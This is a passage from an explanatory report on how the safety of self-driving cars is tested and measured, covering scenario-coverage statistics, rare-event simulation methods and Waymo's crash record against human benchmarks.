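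> weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

A good average result can lead people to trust the system too much. Each image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. The engineers test the system on the images with the highest scores, then report the results and list the slices for which they had too little data.

In a trial with 1,000 images from a public driving dataset, Hüger used six slices. Possible occlusion by a vehicle had the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and motion blur (0.05). An image counted as a critical failure if it belonged to any slice and the detector, a small version of YOLOv8, missed a pedestrian in it.

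| How the 200 test images were chosen | Images with a critical failure | Share of all pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.0% | 4.5% |
| Simple rule for obvious dangers | 35.0% | 5.3% |
| RISC | 98.5% | 12.7% |

Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and so could not be critical failures. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 images from the slices, and 68 of the 200 random images were critical failures. So the detector missed someone in roughly nine out of ten images in the slices, whatever their scores. The trial shows that RISC selects images from the chosen slices, but it is weak evidence that higher scores predict more failures.

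Another problem is that the rules for tagging occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds use the detector's own output, so an image in which the detector misses every pedestrian cannot receive any of these tags. This helps explain why the detector found a larger share of pedestrians in the RISC images, which were supposed to be harder. Using a separate, more accurate detector or human labels would avoid the problem but cost more.

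Of the 1,000 images, only two showed night scenes and only three showed glare. RISC selected both night images and none of the glare images. Under the protocol, the engineers must then report that they have little evidence about either condition. An average over all images would hide this gap. Because RISC deliberately selects an unrepresentative set, its results cannot be used as a failure rate.

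### Estimating what is missing from the list

All of these measures start from a list of tags, categories or slices. Statisticians use how often each listed type occurs to estimate what the list is missing.

Hauer and colleagues treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many stickers a football fan has to buy to complete an album. Each recorded scenario is a sticker, and each scenario type is a picture in the album. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total is still 1. They then simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat the simulation many times. The table shows, for three fictional sets of known types, how many scenarios were enough to include every type in 95% of the simulations.

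| Probability p of the missing type | 15 motorway types | 45 motorway types | 30 city types | 3/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 46,007 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 47,876 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,600 | 300,000 |

Most of the results are close to 3/p, which is the 3/n rule for test miles solved for n. The results for the city types differ because half of those types are very rare, with probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, and testers must find all of those too to complete the collection.

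In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recorded scenarios, more than the 46,561 they need to conclude with 99% confidence that no undiscovered scenario type has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Strictly, the 99% is the chance that the recordings would have included such a type if it existed. This assumes that the scenarios are independent and come from the area where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues note that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

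The method limits the probability of each missing type, but not the number of missing types. Suppose 10,000 further types each have a probability of 1 in 10 million, so that together they make up 0.1% of all scenarios. The 50,000 recordings would include about 50 of these types, and the other 9,950 would still make up almost 0.1% of all scenarios.

The Good–Turing estimate addresses this total directly. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

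> share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

If 50 types appear only once in 10,000 observations, about 0.5% (50/10,000) of future encounters will be of a type testers have not seen. This is because, if one observation is removed at random, the chance that its type does not appear among the other 9,999 is 50 in 10,000, and the next new observation has almost the same chance of being a type not yet seen. In the example with 50,000 recordings, this method gives the correct answer of 0.1% if 50 types appear once and every other type appears more than once.

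An estimate based on 50 types is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of at least 0.14 percentage points in either direction. It also requires independent observations from the traffic the car will drive in. If one snowstorm produces thirty encounters of the same type, that type no longer counts as seen once, even though the testers saw it on only one evening. Counting the types that appear on only one day would be more cautious.

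If 0.5% of scenarios are of an unfamiliar type, a car that meets two scenarios per mile will meet an unfamiliar type once every 100 miles on average. Most of these encounters will be harmless. If one in 1,000 led to a harmful failure, the car would have one such failure per 100,000 miles, but neither statistical method provides that fraction.

### How the definition of a type changes the answer

The number of types seen only once depends on how testers define a type. The table gives invented counts for the same 10,000 observations under different definitions.

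| What defines a type | Types seen exactly once | Estimated share of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 0 | 0% |
| Manoeuvre, weather and road layout | 50 | 0.5% |
| All of these and the appearance of each road user | 4,000 | 40% |
| Every detail, so no two observations match | 10,000 | 100% |

The coupon-collector method has the same problem. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort three-second recordings from highD into categories. They then calculated how many recordings they would need to be 95% confident of including every known category, plus one undiscovered category with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any recording. They would need 3,853 recordings with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The network had learned from 9,841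 recordings, which would be enough only for 64 categories.

This result is compatible with the finding by Hauer and colleagues that the number of known types hardly matters, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two conflict. The rarest types determine how many recordings are needed, and a finer division creates rarer types. The 29,986 recordings are about three times 9,841, as one would expect if the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single recording. The exact numbers do not apply to real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of recordings in which the car stays in its lane, moves left or moves right. This makes lane changes far more common in their data than on the road. Roßberg and colleagues also ran fewer simulations than their own formula required.

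To estimate risk, testers should define each type narrowly enough that the car is about equally likely to fail in all of its scenarios. Types based on tags chosen by people may be too broad. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a portable one. The car should stop at the fixed sign and continue when the way is clear, but at the portable sign it has to wait until the worker turns it. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a simple list of tags would put them in the same type.

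Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case, or unusual situation, as an input with almost zero probability in the data the model learned from. It may contain an unfamiliar object, or the whole image may look different, for instance because of fog. They object to definitions based on human examples because one such definition lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some Level 3 systems drive only in traffic jams.

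This definition suits learned perception better, but it requires testers to estimate the probability of an entire image, which is much harder than counting cut-ins. The definition also leaves out some familiar dangers. A child running out from behind a parked car may be well represented in the training data and still be hard to avoid.

### Could many rare situations dominate the risk?

Finding and fixing failures makes a car much safer if a few kinds of situation cause most of them, but it may help little if the failures are spread across many kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows this with two imagined cases. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The developers drive a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they find.

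| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Billions | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of problem, the developers fix about a thousand and the car is only 1% safer. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together account for a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

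In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect accepted this by employing remote assistants to help cars in confusing situations. Remote help changes the risk only if the car recognises that it needs help, and Koopman points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. He forecasts that it will take at least a decade to catch enough of these situations, if it is possible at all. The example with 100,000 kinds illustrates the effect of a heavy tail but is not evidence that real traffic has one.

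A company could test the idea with its own log of surprises. After 100 million miles, a car in either of Koopman's cases would have had about 100 surprises. If there were 100 possible kinds of surprise, about 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once. If there were 100,000, almost all of the 100 surprises would be of different kinds, so the company could tell the two cases apart after a tenth of the billion miles. Real traffic probably lies between them, so the company would need to keep calculating the Good–Turing share as the mileage grows. A quick fall in the share would mean that the developers are running out of new kinds of surprise, while a share that hardly changes would mean that the tail is heavy.

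The log would have to include surprises that did no harm, a rating of how severe each could have been, and a fixed rule for deciding when two surprises are the same kind. Without severity ratings, a long list of odd but harmless encounters could look like a large risk.

The company would also have to measure what its fixes achieve. Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. Training on a cyclist carrying a ladder might also help the car to recognise one carrying a surfboard, so the risk would fall faster than he calculates. But retraining can also fail to solve even the original problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. To find out which outcome is more common, developers could set aside a group of related situations before each fix and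 test the car on them afterwards.

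## How well can simulation estimate the probability of rare failures?

A simulator can put driving software into the same dangerous situation thousands of times without risk to anyone. To turn the results into a failure rate, testers use a traffic model that randomly draws the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of other road users, ideally as often as they occur in real traffic. Any probability from the simulation is a probability under this model.

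### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws runs from the traffic model and counts the failures. With N runs and a true failure probability p, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

> relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p)) ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

In N simulation runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is N × p, and estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule as a number of runs, 1/(p × ε²), where ε is the relative error. For a failure probability of one in a million, this is 100 million runs. If each run simulates ten seconds of driving in real time, one computer needs 32 years and 1,000 computers need twelve days. A 95% margin of error of 10%,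 instead of a standard error of 10%, takes almost four times as long.

Nearly all of this effort goes into runs in which nothing happens.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous runs more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in the traffic model and q(x) its probability in an altered model. The failure probability is the sum of P(x) over all runs that end in failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

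> p = sum over failing runs of P(x) = sum over failing runs of q(x) × P(x) / q(x)

The last expression is an average over runs from the altered model, in which a failing run counts as P(x)/q(x) and every other run counts as zero. Testers can therefore draw n runs from the altered model and calculate

> estimated p = (1/n) × sum over the failing runs of W(x), with the weight W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

In an invented example, a car fails whenever the vehicle ahead brakes hard while low sun blinds the camera, and never otherwise. Each condition occurs in 1 run in 1,000, independently of the other, so the failure probability is one in a million. The testers alter the model so that each condition occurs in half of the runs. Each failing run has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 4 in a million. Of 300 runs, about 75 will fail, and the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, which is one in a million.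 The relative error is 10%, and plain simulation needed 100 million runs to achieve the same.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true probability, as long as the altered model can still produce every run that could end in failure.

These testers knew which two conditions to make more frequent. People testing a real car usually don't know this, so they need a method that finds the dangerous conditions.

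### Two ways to reach the rare failures

Both methods need a score for how close each run came to a failure. A common choice is the shortest time-to-collision during the run, where time-to-collision is the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

The cross-entropy method improves the altered model in rounds. In the version that O'Kelly and colleagues use, it works like this:

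1. Run a few thousand simulations with the natural traffic model.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, typically the worst 1% to 20%.
3. Adjust the parameters of the model, such as the average speed of the cars behind, so that it produces runs like these more often. Each selected run counts with its weight, which favours runs that are plausible as well as dangerous.
4. Simulate again with the adjusted model and repeat the selection, for a set number of rounds.
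5. Take the model that produced the most dangerous runs, draw a fresh sample from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, needs no altered model. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

> p = P(score below level 1) × P(score below level 2, given below level 1) × P(score below level 3, given below level 2) × …

Six levels with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a combined probability of one in a million. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses a method that sets the levels automatically. With 1,000 runs, for example, it ranks the runs by danger, discards the safest 900 and sets the first level at the cut. It then replaces the discarded runs with copies of the remaining 100 and changes each copy slightly at random, for example by moving a car or adding rain.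 A statistical rule accepts or rejects each change so that the copies keep their natural relative frequencies and stay at least as dangerous as the level requires. The method repeats these steps until the level reaches the definition of a failure, then multiplies the shares of runs that reached each level to estimate the probability of failure.

If the copies were independent, 1,000 runs per level would give a relative error of about 23%, and reducing the error to 10% would take roughly 32,000 runs in total. Because the copies resemble the runs they came from, the number actually needed is higher, but it can still be far below 100 million.

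### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Other methods only look for failures. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls disturbances such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's steps. It receives a reward for causing a crash, and the reward is larger if the disturbances were fairly likely.

Such a search steers its runs towards a crash, so 50 crashes in 1,000 runs do not mean that the crash rate is 5%. The rate is the sum of the natural probabilities of all possible crashes, including those the search never found, so the probability of the most likely crash alone does not give the rate either. Engineers can use the results to repair the software, but O'Kelly and colleagues object that simply finding crashes doesn't tell engineers which ones to repair first.

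*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. Earlier demonstrations had used much simpler driving models. Adaptive stress testing and a second method, which uses a generative model to produce failing runs, both found failures where plain simulation had found none. The paper also extracts patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which can help engineers find the weak point. It classes both methods as importance sampling, but they yield a failure rate only if the testers also calculate the importance weights.

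Another shortcut is to measure the share of possible scenarios that are dangerous for a car, regardless of how often they occur. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes this because it requires no traffic model, and argues that it ranks highly automated cars in about the same order as their crash rates would. That cannot be true in general because the number of scenarios does not determine the risk, as with the areas in ISO 21448.

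### The experiments of 2018 to 2023

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated an automated car driving among five others on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They modelled the other cars' behaviour on videos of real traffic there. They tested two driving programs, one that relied mainly on lidar and an end-to-end network that also received rendered camera images. They counted a run as dangerous if the time-to-collision fell below a fraction of a second.

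The table shows the results for the lidar program at the strictest threshold.

| Method | Runs | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.3 million | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The altered model boxed the car in and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Overall, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. But it also needed 500,000 runs to learn the altered model, which are not included in the table's 100,000. With 600,000 plain runs, the standard error would have been about 5 per million, so at this threshold the method saves effort only if testers can reuse the learned model.

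Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance product from Comma AI. They fed it camera images from a simulated highway and varied the sun, the rain and the behaviour of five other cars. They counted a time-to-collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which includes some very near misses. About 1 run in 10,000 failed. A run lasted up to ten seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so this corresponds to one failure per 1,250 miles.

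Subset simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with plain simulation. Norden and colleagues trained a generative model on the resulting failures, and it reduced the variance by about a factor of 100. Plain simulation did better for events more common than 1 in 1,000. The reference value was uncertain by about 50%, because it came from 160,000 plain runs, which would contain only about 16 failures.

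The failures fell into four groups, defined by sun or rain and by a small or large difference in speed. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either module separately would have missed this failure.

The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles is harder to interpret. At that rate, OpenPilot would have failed about 8,000 times in the more than 10 million miles it had already covered on public roads, yet Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Drivers may have prevented many crashes, and most of the cars had a radar, which the simulator could not model. The estimate therefore describes a camera-only version of OpenPilot on one simulated highway.

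The largest speed-ups come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the automated car to decide when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. In one experiment, they removed the 99.3% of time steps that weren't critical from the training data, and the training then succeeded.

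The next table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
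| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the first of these highways, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 accelerated tests but only 1.6 of every 10 million plain ones, so each accelerated crash counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues checked the accelerated estimate against 234 million plain tests. Those tests would have produced only about 37 crashes, so they confirm the estimate to within about a third.

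The track tests have no such check, because nobody can drive 25 million laps for comparison. The real car, which ran the open-source driving system Autoware, shared the track with simulated vehicles. The speed-ups also do not count the effort of training those vehicles. The traffic model covered the road layout and other vehicles but not the weather, so a failure in low sun could not have contributed to any of these crash rates.

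### Autoware's crash rate in 2025

A University of Michigan group that overlaps with Feng's has since turned the method into a proposed test for regulators. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied it to a newer version of Autoware in a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts, in dry daytime conditions. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their human benchmark of 3.00 crashes per million miles.

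Autoware also passed only 6 of 14 set scenarios. In the scenario with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, it failed 26 of 33 cases. In one failure, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which gave the car enough room to stop, but Autoware braked late and too gently. The laps also exposed a software error that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers then fixed it. Liu and colleagues' crash estimate excludes laps on which the car got stuck, although a stationary car in a roundabout is also a hazard.

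This result is a useful warning about Autoware but only an easy test of the estimation method, because at one crash per 330 miles, plain simulation would reach a relative error of 10% after about 33,000 miles. Accelerating the simulation matters most for cars that crash as rarely as human drivers or less often, but checking the estimate against plain simulation also requires the most simulated miles for those cars.

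### How an accelerated estimate can be confidently wrong

If the car in the low-sun example also fails whenever a lost tyre lies in its lane, which happens in two of every million runs, its true failure probability is three in a million. The testers have not thought of tyres, so the altered model leaves them at their natural frequency, and 300 runs will almost certainly include none. The testers will again report a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10%.

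The method is still technically unbiased. About once in 6,700 repetitions of the whole test, a tyre will appear in a run without low sun or hard braking. That run has a weight of about 4, so it raises the estimate to more than 1 in 100. These rare overestimates bring the average up to three in a million. A company that runs the test once will almost certainly get the low value, and it will not be able to tell from its data that anything is missing.

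*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees, for a finite number of runs, that the error stays within a stated limit with a stated confidence. Guarantees of this kind generally depend on how large the weights can become, so they require many runs in the tyre example. If 300 runs of the altered model produce no unexplained failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of other kinds of failure in that model. Since the weights of those failures may be as high as 4, their natural probability could be up to 4%. Three hundred plain runs without a failure would have given a tighter bound of 1%. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known kind of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

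Subset simulation can also miss failures. It approaches them through runs that become gradually more dangerous, so it may never reach a failure that comes without near misses. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of failure it finds depend on the number of runs and on how widely it searches with random changes.

The weights can also become unstable. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios at every time step. Suppose another car has a 1% chance of making an aggressive move at each of 100 time steps, and the altered model raises this to 10%. A run with ten such moves has a weight of about 0.0000005, while a run with none has a weight of about 14,000. If a run with no aggressive moves ends in a crash, it outweighs all the other crashes together. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering the behaviour of only one vehicle, and only at critical moments, so the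 ratio is exactly 1 nearly everywhere else. Even so, one way of training their network produced a test environment that underestimated the crash rate.

A wrong traffic model is the most serious error because more runs will not reveal it. In the low-sun example, the sun may dazzle human drivers too. If they brake hard five times as often in low sun, the true failure probability is five times the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method still finds dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate. However, the probabilities it estimates are only as accurate as the model.

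Models of human driving are least accurate just before a crash, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a chance of temporarily overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs, and set these chances so that the simulated drivers crashed about as often as people in Michigan do. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. This shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not independent evidence that simulated drivers behave realistically around an automated car, which may brake or hesitate where a person would not.

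*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes such an adjustment in more detail. The adjustment multiplies the probability of each human error by a factor until the mix of simulated crashes fits the records, assuming that crashes increase in proportion to errors. This assumption is reasonable when a single error causes the crash, but if two drivers must make a mistake at the same moment, doubling both probabilities makes the crash four times as frequent.

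How a driver reacts in the last second before impact affects how much harm a crash does. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for often leaving out this reaction, so that simulated drivers crash without trying to brake or swerve. This will tend to make simulated crashes too frequent and too severe. It can also hide crashes that the reaction would cause, such as when a driver swerves to avoid one car and hits another.

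### Simulated objects and simulated sensor data

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality mainly to unrealistic traffic and unrealistic sensor data. Their tests avoided the second problem by giving Autoware the true positions of all objects, so the estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles includes no failures of learned perception.

| Kind of simulation | Where the car's input comes from | Main weakness |
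|---|---|---|
| Object lists | The simulator passes true positions straight to the planner | No perception errors, unless testers add a perception error model |
| Rendered scenes | Graphics software calculates images and lidar signals from 3D models | Surfaces, light and sensor noise differ from the real ones |
| Neural reconstruction | A network fits a 3D model to recordings of a real street and renders it from new positions | Quality drops away from the recorded path and where the sensors had no view |
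| Generative world model | A network predicts the next images from earlier ones and the car's actions | Objects may change or vanish, and there may be no exact list of what is really there |

Simulating sensor data is slow, but tests of end-to-end systems require it. In experiments by O'Kelly and colleagues, runs with camera images took about 15 times as long as runs without them.

Neural reconstruction builds a scene from a recording of a real street, so its images can look very much like the original. Testers can use it to see what would have happened if the car had braked half a second later. It is less useful for adding a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van that the recording car passed on only one side, because the network has to fill in the part of the scene that no sensor recorded.

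World models can generate entire situations, including some that nobody has recorded. Liu and colleagues consider them promising but say closing the gap requires continued research. World models also have a drawback for estimating probabilities, because importance sampling needs the natural probability of each run and many generative models do not provide it.

### What a measured gap permits

To measure the gap, testers can reproduce a real drive in the simulator, with the same positions, speeds and weather, and run the same software on the real and the simulated sensor data. They then compare what the software does, such as when it first detects a pedestrian and when it brakes. Judging the images by eye is a poor substitute, because a difference in texture that nobody notices may still change what a network detects.

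Matched encounters of this kind lead to a simple bound:

> real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of encounters in which the car fails in reality but not in simulation

Suppose testers compare 10,000 representative encounters and never find such a disagreement. By the 3/n rule, the last term could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the simulated failure rate is one in a million, the bound on the real rate is about 301 in a million, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the simulator. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take 3 million matched encounters without a disagreement, as many as it would take to show directly that the failure rate is at most one in a million.

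Testers can learn more from matched encounters by concentrating on rare conditions. If low sun occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, then 3,000 matched encounters in low sun without a disagreement put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the disagreement rate there. Low sun then adds at most one in a million to the overall bound. Every other condition needs its own comparison. Ordinary daylight needs the most encounters because it is the most common condition, but those encounters are also the easiest to collect.

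The traffic model needs its own comparison with real traffic. If no kind of run is more than twice as common on the road as in the model, the real failure probability is at most twice the simulated one. This is straightforward to check for speeds and gaps in everyday traffic, but the model's error for rare runs can be much larger than a factor of two. Even if the model is wrong about only 1% of runs, all the failures could be among them, so a good average match is not enough.

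Test-track experiments can partly close the gap between simulation and real driving. Liu and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware among virtual vehicles and observed a variety of crashes, consistent with their simulation. This checks the simulated brakes and steering against real ones, but they again gave the software the true positions of the other vehicles. They tested perception in a separate trial, in which a Tesla drove towards a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but by the 3/n rule its failure rate could still be more than one in four.

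The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". They must also support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, draft guidance from spring 2026 explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations. In a proposal for this guidance, the European Commission would allow assessors to run their own confirmatory tests virtually, including at or beyond the edge of the ODD, and expects these tests to stay within the scope and capability of the simulation toolchain.

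Under this approach, a toolchain is credible only for a particular use. A manufacturer that has validated its simulator for braking on dry motorways cannot use it to show that the car detects pedestrians in snow. A simulation that supplies the true positions of all objects can support a claim about planning and control, but the manufacturer needs other evidence for learned perception.

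## What does the crash record of driverless fleets show, and does it extend to deaths?

Driverless robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to count their crashes instead of predicting them. Counting crashes requires no traffic model, and the count includes failures that nobody thought to test for. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from one company, Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet.

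### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles with no human driver behind the wheel. It drove 92.1 million of them in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with a human benchmark, the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both numbers include crashes regardless of fault.

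| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and the differences that Waymo reports (55, 357 and 841 fewer crashes). The city-level results imply that one of the three serious crashes happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

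With only three serious crashes, the true rate could be quite different from the observed one. For the upper end of a 95% interval, the earlier formula for the bound after three deaths, with 2.5% in place of 5%, gives 8.77 expected crashes over this distance. The lower end is 0.62 expected crashes, the level at which three or more would have had a 2.5% chance of occurring. Dividing by the mileage gives between 0.2 and 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, with 1.1 as the best estimate. The human benchmark is 21. If the benchmark is correct, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%, which is too large to be due to chance.

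Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark (92%) in its data to December 2025, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 47 fewer (94%) in the data to March. Both results imply about three crashes, so Waymo's count stayed the same while the benchmark grew by about 12. However, the latest count may still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports that it has to request, and it marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by the time of publication.

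### What companies have to report

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under a Standing General Order from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It also covers Level 2 systems, which a human driver must supervise.

Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. Under the amended order, they must report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000. If the damage is less, they must report the crash only if no other vehicle was involved or the automated car struck another vehicle or object. Waymo points out that no human crash data follow such a rule, so it has stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a human benchmark. The change should not affect the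 categories in the table, because companies still have to report every injury and every airbag deployment.

According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency in January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school earlier that day. Waymo filed the report required by the order five days later. NHTSA then opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The child had minor injuries, so the crash counts as an any-injury crash.

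Raw totals from these reports are easy to misread because they include very minor collisions and rise with mileage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), for example, cites 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A fleet that doubles its mileage will also report about twice as many crashes if its safety stays the same.

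### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Human drivers don't report every scrape, and they drive on different roads from a robotaxi. Waymo adjusts for this in five steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, without freeways.
3. Count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes.
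4. For the any-injury category, add the crashes that nobody reported to the police. A national estimate puts these at 32% of all injury crashes, so the correction amounts to dividing the reported number by 0.68.
5. Reweight the crash rates according to where in each city Waymo drives.

The third step prevents the easy mistake of comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

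The fifth step divides the map into small cells:

> benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles there, the human benchmark for Waymo is 4.8. The adjustment is reasonable because a person who drove where Waymo drives would also crash more than average, but it can change the result considerably.

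The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the any-injury benchmark would fall from 1,024 to about 700 crashes, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo has announced that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Without the correction, that number would be closer to 510. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments lack this correction, so they are probably too low and understate Waymo's advantage.

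### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, used a different method. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) left the human crash reports unchanged and removed robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes (such as a parking gate arm hitting the car) or happened while a human was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, answering yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation.

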